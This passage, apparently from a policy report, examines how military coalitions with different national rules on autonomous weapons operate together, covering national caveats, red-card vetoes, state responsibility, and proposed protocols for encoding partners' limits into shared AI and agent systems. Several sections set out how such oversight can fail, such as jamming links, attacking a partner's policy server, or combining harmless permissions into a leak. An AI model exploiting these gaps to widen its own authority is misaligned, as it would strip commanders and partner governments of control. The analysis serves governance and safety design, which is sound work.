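The routes and the objections to them lead to different expectations for different partnerships. Each row below applies to one kind of action.

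| Conditions | Expected effective standard | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One partner can act alone and the effects reach everyone | The most permissive partner's, though the others keep their written rules | The strict partners' safeguards still prevent the harm |
| The action needs a component from every partner, and each can withhold its own | The strictest partner's | A partner's component contributes to actions its rules forbid |
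| Buyers can switch quickly, dislike the restriction, and matter more to suppliers than the restriction does | Restrictions loosen towards the most permissive supplier's | A supplier loses the business and keeps its restriction |
| A strict partner has a large market or an irreplaceable component, and separate versions are expensive | The strict partner's | Suppliers make a permissive version for everyone else |
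| The level of autonomy is a cheap setting | Each customer's own | Suppliers apply one level to all customers |
| A joint limit needs unanimity, and without one each partner follows its own rules | The most permissive partner's, or a limit that changes none of its practices | The permissive partner accepts a limit that restricts what it already does |
| Rivals can observe each other, expect a large shared loss, and can slow down in response | Mutual restraint | Rivals speed up after one of them slows down |

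The order of events matters when testing the third row. A supplier that drops a restriction after losing a contract is probably responding to competition. If it does so after a year of reliable operation, it may have changed its mind about the risk, in which case it would have loosened its standard even without rivals.

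## National caveats: how military allies with different rules operate together

Military coalitions rarely set the same limits for all their members. They agree on a common plan, and each government then forbids its own troops to carry out the parts it objects to, a restriction known as a national caveat. Governments imposed caveats long before autonomous weapons became an issue, so past operations provide evidence about how allies with different rules fight together.

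### What allies require of autonomous weapons

The United States has published unusually detailed rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to cyber tools, mines or unarmed vehicles. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to a Department of Defense summary. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive leaves open who decides what level is appropriate. Some autonomous weapons need a review by senior officials, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that no weapon had needed one as of 2019. It also reported that the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for urgent military need. The directive therefore sets a procedure for approving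 autonomy but no ceiling below level 3.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the 2023 directive, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Five days later, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would define what human judgment involves. Weapons would have to allow supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. A weapon can allow supervision without anybody supervising it, so even this text would not clearly reduce how much autonomy the United States allows. The House committee's version gave the Pentagon more discretion. The Pentagon is also setting deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Allies that wrote their own rules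 to fit the 2023 directive may have to revisit them.

European governments use stricter language, but their positions differ (*Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, Articles of War, 2026). Britain opposes weapons that operate without "context-appropriate" human involvement and has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. Germany holds that humans must make life-and-death decisions, but that the degree of human control required depends on the weapon and the situation. France would ban weapons that operate outside human control and a chain of command. It would accept "partially autonomous" weapons if humans exercise judgment when programming them and setting their operating limits.

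Japan told the UN in 2024 that it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons that work without human involvement. Australia's 2019 paper for the UN's expert group describes a "system of control", in which design, testing, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures together keep a weapon under human control. None of these governments uses the four levels of autonomy, so the last column of the table is an inference.

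| Country | What it requires | Ceiling this seems to imply for lethal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | 3, after review |
| Britain | Context-appropriate human involvement | 3 in some contexts |
| France | Human control in programming and in setting the limits of operation | 3 within those limits |
| Germany | A human decision over life and death | 1 or 2 |
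| Japan | Some human involvement | Unclear |
| Australia | Human control across the weapon's whole life | Unclear, since much of the control comes before launch |

The main disagreement is over when a human must decide. For example, a drone might circle over an area for two hours and attack any air-defence radar that switches on. A human chose the area and the hours but not the radar. France could argue that the human exercised judgment by setting those limits. Germany would have to decide whether choosing an area counts as deciding over life and death. Such differences also affect joint projects, such as the fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing to fly alongside uncrewed aircraft.

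An article on The Cove, a professional forum of the Australian Army, identifies three policy formulations among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same body of law. It offers draft procedures for individual units because formal doctrine does not yet include any.

### Why NATO's principles do not settle the threshold

NATO adopted six Principles of Responsible Use for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The responsibility principle requires members to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Governability includes "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

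Oktenli is correct that the principles set no threshold, and they do not name an official who decides what is appropriate. Human Rights Watch's objection to the American directive is therefore even more relevant here, since NATO has 32 governments that could each decide differently. The lawfulness principle refers to both national and international law, so it accommodates members whose national laws differ. The principles are more useful to C in the harbour example, where traceability gives C a reason to ask A for records of what the system did, and governability gives C a reason to ask for an off switch.

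NATO had practical reasons to avoid the question. Hill, its former legal adviser, suggests that members hesitated to duplicate the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. They were more interested in AI for surveillance and cyber defence, which seemed closer to practical use.

### From declaration to red card

Suppose C joins a NATO operation with armed drones and a staff of officers, but requires a human to approve every strike by its forces. C declares this caveat to NATO and to the other contingents. Not every government declares its caveats. In Kosovo, the violence that followed the declaration of independence in 2008 may have exposed restrictions that some allies had never declared. Some units also avoided certain operations without being ordered to, because they feared a political backlash at home. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012) reports that officers called these limits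 "soft caveats". Scholars have no agreed definition of a caveat, as *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018) points out, so studies may count different things.

Planners then have to work around the caveat. Coalitions often keep a matrix of each state's position on issues likely to arise, as Goddard (2017) describes in *Understanding the Challenge of Legal Interoperability in Coalition Operations*. The headquarters can use this matrix to give C's drones only missions that leave time for a human to approve each strike.

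When the headquarters proposes a target, the coalition commander reviews it, usually at the same time as a national officer from each state whose people or equipment might take part. Each national officer holds their state's "red card", the authority to refuse on its behalf. The officer needs enough imagery and intelligence to judge the target, and legal advice on the state's own position. Some officers can decide on the spot, while others must consult their government. If an officer refuses, that state's forces stay out, but the commander may still carry out the strike with another state's forces.

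Even after C's officer agrees, C's drone operators may fire only when both the coalition's rules and C's own rules allow it. This matters most in unplanned encounters, which no red-card holder has reviewed.

### Who imposed caveats in Afghanistan

NATO's force in Afghanistan (ISAF) had to manage between 50 and 80 known caveats, plus an unknown number of unwritten ones. Saideman and Auerswald studied the years 2003 to 2009 to find out why some governments imposed more caveats on their troops than others. They interviewed about 85 senior officials and officers, including two ISAF commanders. They also rated the caveats of 16 countries with more than 500 soldiers in Afghanistan, looking mainly at where the troops could go and whether they could attack.

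Their explanation starts with who makes decisions. In a coalition government, the least enthusiastic party can demand caveats in return for agreeing to send troops. These are hard to remove because the parties must agree again. A president, or a prime minister whose party has a majority, can decide alone or delegate the decision. The caveats then depend on that person's experience, and especially on whether they care more about the mission's results or the troops' conduct.

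| Government | Loose caveats | Medium, then loose | Medium | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for at least part of the operation | Denmark | None | Netherlands, Norway, Sweden | Belgium, Germany, Italy, Turkey |
| Other | Poland, United Kingdom, United States | Canada, France | Australia | Romania, Spain |

Seven of the eight coalition governments kept medium or tight caveats, compared with three of the other eight. The pattern fits the explanation, but the sample is small, and the evidence comes partly from interviews and press accounts because many governments classify their rules of engagement. Turkey's classification is also doubtful, because it is counted as a coalition government but had been under single-party rule since 2002. If Turkey moves to the other group, the comparison becomes six of seven against four of nine, a smaller difference.

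Canada changed from a restrictive ally to a flexible one mainly because a new general took over. It had a minority government from 2004, but the opposition parties were too divided to impose restrictions, so the chief of the defence staff largely decided what its troops could do. Ray Henault, who held that post until 2005, was influenced by an earlier mission in Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had beaten a prisoner to death. Under him, officers had to ask Ottawa before risky operations, and the answer sometimes took 24 hours or more. His successor, Rick Hillier, had commanded ISAF and resented such restrictions. He let officers act first and explain afterwards. An ally's autonomy ceiling could change just as quickly if one official controls it.

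Germany's parliament had to approve each deployment. The government mostly kept its troops in the north of Afghanistan and allowed them to use lethal force only when an attack was under way or imminent. German soldiers who trained Afghan battalions stayed behind when those battalions went to fight elsewhere. After violence spread to the north in 2009, the defence minister lifted some restrictions on offensive operations. Members of the parliamentary defence committee found out only months later, so for a time German troops operated under looser rules than legislators believed they had approved.

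President Jacques Chirac kept most regular French troops in Kabul, which was relatively quiet. After 2007, his successor, Nicolas Sarkozy, sent forces to more dangerous areas, partly because he wanted more influence in NATO. This is some evidence that the prospect of influence in an alliance can lead a cautious member to become more permissive, even without competition for customers.

Saideman and Auerswald argue that political institutions explain these differences better than public opinion, the level of threat or national military culture do. Their later book, *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), draws on more than 250 interviews and also traces caveats to the way each country's government works.

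### Fighting beside an ally that uses a banned weapon

Some caveats reflect political caution and others law. NATO's tradition of legal interoperability lets each member follow its own law. Goddard writes that allies' legal positions may differ because they have joined different treaties, read the same rule differently, apply it differently to the same facts, or accept different levels of risk that a court will rule against them. The United States, for example, considers it lawful to attack economic targets that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as the oil that Islamic State sold. Many allies consider this view of lawful targets too broad, according to Articles of War's *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (2024).

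A state can't easily escape its obligations by putting its troops under a foreign commander. In *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights attributed the conduct of Dutch soldiers in Iraq to the Netherlands, even though a British headquarters had operational control of them. The Dutch government had kept full command and its own rules on the use of force.

Cluster munitions are a hard case because many of America's allies have banned them and the United States has not. These weapons scatter smaller bomblets, some of which don't explode on landing and endanger civilians later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its members to use them or help anyone else use them. By 2017, at least 21 of America's 27 NATO allies had joined. If they had interpreted the ban on assistance strictly, they might have had to stop fighting alongside American forces.

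Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons themselves, or "expressly request" their use when they alone control the choice of munitions. They must also tell such allies about their obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

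Suppose a Dutch patrol comes under fire and asks for air support. If an American headquarters chooses the aircraft and bombs, the patrol is allowed to ask for help even though the Americans might use cluster munitions. If the Dutch officer alone chooses the bombs, the officer can't ask for cluster munitions. Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions disagree about cases in between, such as whether they may refuel an aircraft carrying these weapons.

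Governments have made similar arrangements for landmines. Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Montenegro, Poland and the United Kingdom joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but declared that their forces may give indirect support to partners that use them. Countries bound by stricter rules may also leave the treaty that imposes them, as Lithuania's parliament voted to do with the cluster munitions convention in July 2024 because of the threat from Russia.

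A future treaty on autonomous weapons could include a clause like Article 21, but it would be harder to apply. Soldiers can recognise a cluster bomb by sight, but the same drone may operate at level 1 or level 3 depending on a setting. What counts as a request is also less clear. If C knows that its radar data will automatically trigger an unsupervised attack by A, sending the data comes close to asking for the attack, even though A controls the weapon.

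### Helping an ally break the law

International law also limits how far one state may help another. Under Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another commit a wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would be unlawful for both states. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential. According to the commission's commentary, the helping state must also intend to make the act easier. Goddard notes that critics consider this intent requirement too restrictive.

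These conditions produce different results depending on what A does with C's radar data:

- A's system lawfully destroys a hostile drone without human approval. C's policy forbids unsupervised fire, but C has not helped A break international law.
- A's system repeatedly attacks fishing boats because it can't distinguish them from military vessels. C knows this and keeps sending data. Attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from military targets are unlawful for both states, so C may share responsibility.
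- C has joined a treaty that bans unsupervised weapons, and A has not. C is not responsible under Article 16, because the attack is lawful for A. The treaty itself might still forbid C to help, as the cluster munitions convention does.

Article 16 therefore does not turn C's ceiling into a limit on A. The Geneva Conventions add a duty to "ensure respect" for the law of war. States must not encourage or assist violations and must take active steps to get the parties to a conflict to respect the law. The duty is particularly strong towards a partner in a joint operation, according to *Closer to home*, an article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*.

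Some governments have written conditions on assistance into national law. The Leahy Law bars the United States from assisting a foreign military unit if there is credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights. The law applies to individual units, so the government can cut off one brigade and keep helping the rest of an army. But the State and Defense Departments do not count civilian harm during combat as such a violation. A partner's autonomous weapon could therefore cause serious civilian harm without triggering the law.

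In July 2025, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a state's responsibility for an ally's conduct. The United States uses a satellite relay station at its Ramstein air base in Germany to pass signals to and from its drones. Two Yemenis whose relatives died in an American drone strike in 2012 argued that Germany had to do more to make the United States comply with international law. The court held that Germany can have a duty to protect people abroad from another state's conduct, but only if there is a sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger that the other state will systematically violate international law. It rejected the complaint because it found no such danger. It also gave weight to the German government's own legal assessment, as long as it was tenable.

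The judgment leaves a host state plenty of room to cooperate with a more permissive ally, but it makes the pattern of the ally's conduct important. If a shared AI system makes the same unlawful mistake in every similar situation, a court could more easily call the violations systematic than if different pilots had made separate errors.

### Whether the strictest member governs

Goddard describes the strictest-member rule, which limits joint action to what every participant permits, as one extreme. At the other extreme, each state follows its own rules, and the coalition forbids only what all its members forbid. A common strict rule is simple but stops states from doing things they consider lawful. Letting each state follow its own rules avoids this problem but makes it harder for a commander to predict what each contingent will do. Most coalitions choose something in between, and a common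 rule becomes more attractive as they integrate more closely.

Caveats put NATO nearer to the flexible extreme, because each country's caveat binds only its own forces. In Afghanistan, commanders often got around a caveat by using different troops. When Hillier, a Canadian, commanded ISAF, he found the Canadian contingent so restricted that he frequently turned to other countries' soldiers. The strict members kept their standards without limiting the whole coalition to them.

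The strictest member does set the rules for the whole coalition when nobody can replace its contribution, such as C's radar in the harbour example. A caveat's effect on the coalition therefore depends more on what the state would withdraw than on how strict the caveat is.

C has less of this leverage when it contributes data, because A can keep using what C has already shared. *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin-Greenberg, 2020) gives the example of Turkey, which may have used intelligence from operations against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces in Syria. AI makes the problem harder because, once A has trained a target-recognition model on C's images, C can stop sending new ones but can't easily remove what the model has learned. To keep its caveat meaningful, C would have to restrict A's use of the data before sharing it.

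Cautious states can also lose leverage by depending on permissive ones. European programmes rely heavily on American cloud services, software and advanced components. The 2026 Articles of War analysis asks whether European governments can enforce their own standards of human control in such programmes. A German officer may hold a red card but lack the technical access to check what the American software did.

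The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that the most permissive partner sets the standard. The claim holds for actions that a permissive ally can carry out alone. But caveats kept restricted contingents out of missions their governments opposed, often for years and despite heavy pressure from allies, so the effective standard differed between contingents.

### What caveats cost and what allies get in return

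Caveats shift danger onto allies that have fewer of them. The American general John Craddock said caveats "increase the risk to every service member" in Afghanistan. Some soldiers called heavily restricted contingents "rations-consumers" because they used supplies but did little of the fighting. Saideman and Auerswald link caveats and limits on troop numbers to the United States' decision to nearly double its force in 2009, since the existing troops could not be used freely enough.

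National caveats also cause delay. After a large prison break in 2008, a French training team and the Afghan battalion it accompanied reached the area about 24 hours late because the team needed permission from Paris. Canadian officers said the delay significantly affected an important operation.

AI could make the burden unequal in another way. Lin-Greenberg expects some allies to develop military AI much faster than others, leaving a few states to do most of the work. This happened with precision-guided weapons in the 1999 air war over Kosovo, when many NATO members had few of them. An ally with a low autonomy ceiling could also leave more of the work to others, even if it owned the latest technology, because its rules would keep that technology out of the fastest missions.

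A country that cannot restrict what its troops do may send none at all. A reluctant party in a coalition government will often accept a deployment only with conditions. The Dutch government fell in 2010 over whether to extend its mission in Afghanistan. Even if C's forces can take on only 60 of every 100 tasks, they help, unless working around their restrictions takes up more of the military coalition's capacity than they add.

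Opting out can also make agreement possible. In 2011 NATO agreed to intervene in Libya, although Saideman (2009) had thought that the divisions behind the caveats made it unlikely to agree soon on another mission outside its own area. The US defence secretary Robert Gates complained that every member had voted for the Libya mission but fewer than a third had been willing to take part in air strikes. His complaint also suggests that the vote succeeded because members could support the operation without joining the strikes.

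This argument is strongest when a coalition needs political support or extra troops, and weaker when a shared system needs a particular component at a particular moment. A headquarters can send a different battalion, but it may have no time to replace a radar that drops out during an attack.

### When the system acts before an officer can object

The red card works only if an officer has time to use it. Lin-Greenberg argues that AI shortens that time because allies can find targets faster and opponents can attack faster. In an American exercise, one sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, and the network automatically directed another sensor to identify it. AI then selected the best platform to attack the ship and sent the targeting data to a nearby destroyer. In a coalition, those components might belong to several countries, each with its own red-card holder. Hill warned that NATO members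 could see such speed as a way around the alliance's political control and its practice of deciding by consensus.

Until 1978, analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an invasion, which gave NATO about a week to choose a response. Military modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and NATO's decision time to four days. In response, the alliance gave senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures without waiting for political approval. It later considered similar advance authority for missile defence, because an incoming missile would leave no time to consult.

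Lin-Greenberg suggests the same approach for operations at machine speed. Governments would agree beforehand on what commanders may do, and commanders would then act without asking again. He recognises that a junior commander might use force in ways the governments did not want. An opponent could also exploit the arrangement by feeding commanders false orders or intelligence.

Advance authority suits some caveats better than others. Engineers can turn "Do not operate outside the northern region" into a geographic limit, so no officer needs to object. "Do not fire unless an attack is under way" is harder to implement because the system has to recognise an attack. Canada's old requirement to ask Ottawa before operations with "a higher degree of risk" depended on somebody judging each case. If C's caveat is that one of its officers must be able to refuse each engagement, no advance instruction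 can fully replace that officer's decision. Once C accepts advance limits, its forces operate at level 3 within those limits.

The officer who sets the limits also needs to understand the system. Red-card holders in past operations could question the people who had identified a target. Lin-Greenberg points out that many AI systems can't explain how they reached a conclusion and that allied populations trust AI to different degrees. In a 2018 survey, 13% of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States and 43% in Turkey. These figures measure general attitudes, not military officers' judgment, but they suggest that governments could face different amounts of public pressure when deciding how much to authorise in advance.

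For engagements that last seconds, C has two realistic choices. It can keep its components out, which preserves its officer's right to refuse but may leave its own forces unprotected. Or it can decide beforehand when its components may take part, and have engineers write those conditions into the shared system as limits that other countries' machines can read.

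## Combining partners' limits inside a shared system

To write C's conditions into a shared system, engineers need them in a form that software can check. "A human must approve every engagement" might become the entry "disabling a drone: level 1". Once every partner has supplied such entries, the system can compute the joint limit before it acts. Oktenli recommends that each NATO ally declare its threshold in machine-readable form, and that the shared system apply the strictest one by default and record which threshold it used.

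Armed forces have not settled how to combine partners' limits in a shared system. Air University's *Autonomous Systems, National ROE, and Legal Frameworks in Coalition Mosaic Warfare*, a research question from US Air Force headquarters, asks how a coalition could coordinate national rules of engagement without slowing its forces. It also asks what gives an autonomous system a nationality. Partners would need to know this before letting the owner's rules govern the system.

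### The Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol

In July 2026 Geopolitical Monitor published a detailed proposal, the Coalition Authority Interoperability Protocol. The article illustrates it with two imagined operations and describes no trial.

Each country first writes a national authority profile and files it in the coalition's shared registry before any particular deployment. The profile lists the country's tiers of authority, what each tier permits, the thresholds between tiers and the legal basis for each.

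The system then compares the profiles in pairs to find equivalent tiers. An American tier that allows a human to veto would match a partner's tier that requires a working override. An American tier that lets a system start a defensive engagement by itself may match nothing in a stricter partner's profile, in which case the coalition can't use that tier in any operation the partner joins. A, B and C need three comparisons, while all 32 NATO members would need 496. But each comparison depends only on the two countries, so they can reuse it in every coalition they both join.

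The system uses these comparisons to compute a "dependency cap", the highest tier that every participant has endorsed. For the harbour drone, that is min(3, 2, 1) = 1. The system recomputes the cap when a partner joins or leaves, a country amends its profile, or the mission changes, for example from a patrol to open fighting. Different parts of the operation can have different caps, so C's limit on disabling drones need not slow down the machines that move supplies.

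A coalition order also needs digital signatures. Each country keeps its signing keys in its own hardware, and the order is valid only if enough countries sign. Before they deploy, the partners negotiate how many countries must sign for each type of action. The last column of the table assumes that each country's link works 95% of the time and that links fail independently.

| Type of action | Suggested threshold | Signatures needed from A, B and C | Chance that enough partners can sign |
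|---|---|---|---|
| Intercepting a confirmed incoming threat | One partner | 1 | 99.99% |
| Attacking a target in a category approved beforehand | A majority | 2 | 99.3% |
| Attacking any other target | Every partner | 3 | 85.7% |

Jamming would probably hit several links at once, so the true cost of requiring unanimity could be higher.

The cap and the signatures protect C in different ways. With a cap of 1, a human must approve the interception of a drone, but one signature is enough, and it may come from A's officer. If C insists on approval by one of its own officers, it has to write that into its profile or negotiate a higher threshold. For targets in an approved category, A and B can outvote C. A strike could also go ahead after C refused under the red-card system, but C's forces stayed out of it. Here C's radar might still be guiding the attack. The thresholds also need careful checking.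 For an imagined patrol by the United States, Japan, India and Australia, Geopolitical Monitor suggests requiring two signatures out of four for attacks on approved categories, which would let two countries order an attack that the other two oppose.

Afterwards, investigators need to know who authorised what, but each country's log is classified. The protocol therefore links the logs through hashes, which are short codes computed from a log's contents. When C's radar passes a contact to B's software, C publishes a hash of the relevant entries. Nobody can read the entries from the hash, but if someone alters them later, they will no longer match it. An agreed body can then trace each step to a national source. A match doesn't prove that the original entries were accurate.

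To handle failures, the design lets any change that narrows the coalition's authority take effect at once, but requires evidence of recovery and fresh authorisation to restore it. If A cannot reach C to confirm a shared action, the authority for that action shrinks. A drone that loses contact falls back to the strictest ceiling that its standing authorisation allows. If two parts of the coalition make conflicting decisions while separated, they adopt the more cautious one when they reconnect.

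This lets an opponent reduce what the coalition may do by jamming the network. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which also proposes recording national caveats in machine-readable contracts, instead has the commander set the area, period and classes of target beforehand. If communications are lost, the system checks those limits on board and keeps working within them. Jamming then does less to stop the mission, but a cut-off system may act on limits that its commander would have changed.

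### When C leaves and when C goes silent

If C withdraws, the cap rises to min(3, 2) = 2, and the system may then disable a drone as long as B's officer can veto. A and B may act faster but might detect the drone later, because C takes its radar with it. Any attack on an approved category of target still needs a majority, which is two signatures whether there are three partners or two. This signature rule therefore becomes stricter, since A and B must now both sign.

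The system must not treat a broken link to C as a withdrawal. Otherwise, an opponent could raise the ceiling from 1 to 2 by jamming C. Since the protocol lets authority grow only after fresh authorisation, a lost link can lower the ceiling but not raise it. The system should count C as having left only if C signed the withdrawal.

A cap that rises when the strictest partner leaves also gives the others a motive to exclude that partner. A and B gain one level of autonomy by running the harbour without C.

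Partners could also skip the joint cap and let each machine carry its owner's rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a file that sits with an AI agent and specifies what the agent must, may and must not do. *Boundary Crossing*, a hypothetical scenario by Mavračić on a company blog, describes three drones from different countries near a disputed coast. One drone finds a possible target close to a jurisdictional boundary, 47 seconds after new rules arrived. Its policy card blocks the strike, locks the weapon and alerts the commander, while the other two drones continue under their own rules.

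Like any rule that lets the owner decide, this one works less well when C's radar, B's software and A's jammer jointly produce one action, because only A's rules apply to the jammer.

### Which rule wins by default

Companies face a similar problem when the legal, finance and personnel departments all write rules about who may open a file. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0*, a 2024 draft from a standards body, defines several ways for software to combine such rules:

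- Deny overrides: one refusal blocks the action.
- Permit overrides: one permission allows it.
- First applicable: the software goes down a list and follows the first rule that covers the request.
- Deny unless permit: the software refuses unless at least one rule permits the action.
- Permit unless deny: the software allows the action unless at least one rule forbids it.

Suppose the harbour system requests permission to disable a drone at level 2, with one of B's officers able to veto. A and B permit this. The table shows the results if C forbids it and if an error prevents the software from checking C's rule. The last column shows the result for a request that no partner's rules mention.

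| Combining rule | C forbids it | C's rule can't be checked | No partner has a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides | Refused | Error, no decision | No decision |
| Permit overrides | Allowed | Allowed | No decision |
| First applicable, A listed first | Allowed | Allowed | No decision |
| First applicable, C listed first | Refused | Error, no decision | No decision |
| Deny unless permit | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
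| Permit unless deny | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |

"Deny unless permit" lets A overrule C, even though it sounds strict. Under "permit unless deny", C's refusal takes effect, but not when C's server is down, so an opponent could loosen the system by attacking that server. With "first applicable", whoever orders the list decides which partner prevails. Where the table shows no decision, the outcome depends on how engineers programmed the component that carries out decisions.

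None of the five fully implements the strictest-member rule, which requires every partner's permission. If A and B permit an action and C has no rule about it, all five allow it even though C never permitted it. Engineers can fix this by combining two of the five. They first apply "deny unless permit" to each partner's own rules, which turns a missing rule or an error into a denial. They then apply "deny overrides" to the three results, so the system acts only if all three partners permit the action.

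Product defaults also affect the shared system's limits. OASIS explains that vendors ship computing platforms with the "maximum possible privilege" so that even customers with the most permissive policies can use them. Customers with stricter policies have to restrict the platform themselves. If partners connect such products and keep the default settings, the shared system starts out close to the most permissive partner's standard, even if nobody argued for it. This gives some support to the claim that the most permissive partner prevails, but an administrator can reverse the outcome by changing a setting.

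### Permissions that narrow at each handover

AI agents from different organisations increasingly hand tasks to one another, and each handover could pass on more authority than the original owner intended. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent that process a patient's claim together. It proposes that each agent carry a signed digital credential that identifies the agent and the person it acts for, and lists what that person has allowed. The method extends OAuth, the protocol that lets an app read someone's online calendar without their password. Putting the limits in the agent's instructions is weaker, because the agent may not follow them and the other organisation never sees them.

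Suppose the hospital allows the insurer's agent to read one patient's file for 24 hours. The hospital also requires one of its employees to approve any transfer of the file to another company, so its ceiling for that action is 1. The insurer has no such requirement, so its ceiling is 3. The insurer's agent then asks a contractor's agent to check a scan. It can pass on permission to read that scan for an hour, since that is less than it received. It can't pass on access to the whole file for a week, and it can't drop the approval requirement, because the ceiling for the transfer stays at min(1, 3) = 1.

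*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes a protocol that sends such requests to the employee's phone, so the employee does not have to sit waiting for them. The agent continues with other work in the meantime.

Several 2026 designs enforce this narrowing with cryptography. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the agent that hands over a task signs the new, narrower permission, and the software rejects any request that would widen it. Before an action, the software checks every link back to the original grant and confirms that no one has revoked any of them. If the hospital cancels its grant, the contractor's agent loses access too. *InterSAGE* (2026) computes each narrowing as a set intersection, keeping only what both the old permission and the new limit allow. This is the same operation as the strictest-member rule, applied along a chain of agents.

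*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, no agent in such a chain can exceed the original grant. The software must verify the credential at every handover, the credential must contain the actual limits and not just a label such as "claims access", and agents that share an allowance must draw on it one at a time. Otherwise, two agents sharing a budget of 1,000 could check the balance at the same moment and each spend 800. Human approval causes almost all the delay, because the checks take little time. One system that the paper cites needed about 0.22 milliseconds per handover, so a chain of five would take roughly one millisecond.

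In May 2026 guidance quoted by Global Security Review, the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies urged organisations that use agents to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Narrow permissions contain risk because an attacker who takes over the contractor's agent can access only one scan for an hour, instead of the patient's whole file.

Even so, narrowing has gaps that matter when partners disagree:

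- Existing standards can record that one agent acted for another without reducing what the second may do, as *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out. A complete record of handovers is no evidence that anyone narrowed the permissions.
- Harmless permissions can be harmful together. An agent that may read patient files and may also email outsiders can leak the files, even if each permission was reasonable when somebody granted it.
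- Two partners may authorise the same agent separately. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design that keeps a shared agent available as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If C withdrew its permission and A did not, the agent would keep working, much as under "permit overrides".
- A chain contains only the limits of the partners it passes through. If A's agent hands a task straight to B's, C's ceiling never enters the calculation, even when both agents rely on C's radar data.

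The infrastructure is also least mature between organisations, where partners need it most. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* finds that current methods work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company, but have significant gaps when agents enter another organisation's systems. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) compared five protocols that agents use to communicate and found that none supports voting or preserves dissent. Partners would therefore need an additional layer to require approval from two of the three, or to keep a lasting record that C objected. Researchers have proposed parts of such a layer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes permissions that are valid only if a set number of parties approve. *MPAC* (2026) would have agents announce what they intend to do before acting, record each party's position in a conflict, and let humans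 override them at any stage.

### An early test with coalition agents

Military researchers tried a simpler form of automatic restriction more than twenty years ago. *Coalition Agents Experiment* (Allsopp, Beautement and colleagues, 2002) describes demonstrations set in an imaginary African conflict. Software agents from the United States, Britain and a fictional host country, Gao, planned an operation together. The researchers grouped the agents into national and functional domains, each with its own policies. Software outside the agents enforced these policies, so they applied even to faulty or hostile agents.

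In the scenario, the other partners distrusted Gao, and Gao's agent tried to overload the coalition's computers. A monitoring program detected the excessive use and automatically cut the agent's computing resources. A human operator could cut them further. According to Tate, Allsopp and colleagues in *Coalition Agents eXperiment*, American, British and Australian defence research programmes funded the project, which held demonstrations in 2000, 2001 and 2002.

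The demonstration shows that a shared system can restrict one partner's agent without that agent's cooperation. But it followed a script, and the policy limited processing power, which is much easier to measure than authority to use force. It did not compare cautious teams with permissive or mixed ones, so it can't show whether a permissive agent changes how a team behaves. Allsopp and colleagues also left unpredictable changes in membership for future work. When partners joined or left, a system with a joint cap would have to recompute the cap.

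### Legal judgement and levels of authority

Many legal rules can't be expressed as levels. For example, the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and a number in a profile can't determine whether it would be. The usual reply is that a cap only determines who makes that judgement. At level 1, an officer still weighs the harm to civilians for each attack. The reply is weaker at level 3, where people have to make most of that judgement when they set the bounds, before they know the circumstances.

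Matching the tiers is a harder problem. If two allies both list a tier as "a human approves", the system could record the tiers as equivalent even if the allies disagree about whether an approval still covers a tank formation that has scattered since it was given. Oktenli describes an ally that treats an engagement as routine self-defence that needs no specific authorisation, so that ally's profile might have no matching tier. *Overlaying Governance* acknowledges a similar limitation for software agents, because what counts as a narrower permission depends on the field.

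The protocol treats an ambiguous profile as a failure and falls back to the strictest limit that the trusted members can jointly support. That is safe, but a coalition with many ambiguous profiles would rarely benefit from autonomy. Oktenli's suggestion that allies rehearse disagreements in exercises seems more useful here. Officers from each country could work through the case of the scattered tanks and see whether their tiers really match.

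Some governments also have no settled rule to encode. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on civilian AI and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements in areas such as limiting what AI systems are permitted to do and controlling their deployment. The figures exclude military AI, where rules may be more developed, but they suggest that many partners would have to write their limits before they could share them.

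### Secrecy and probing

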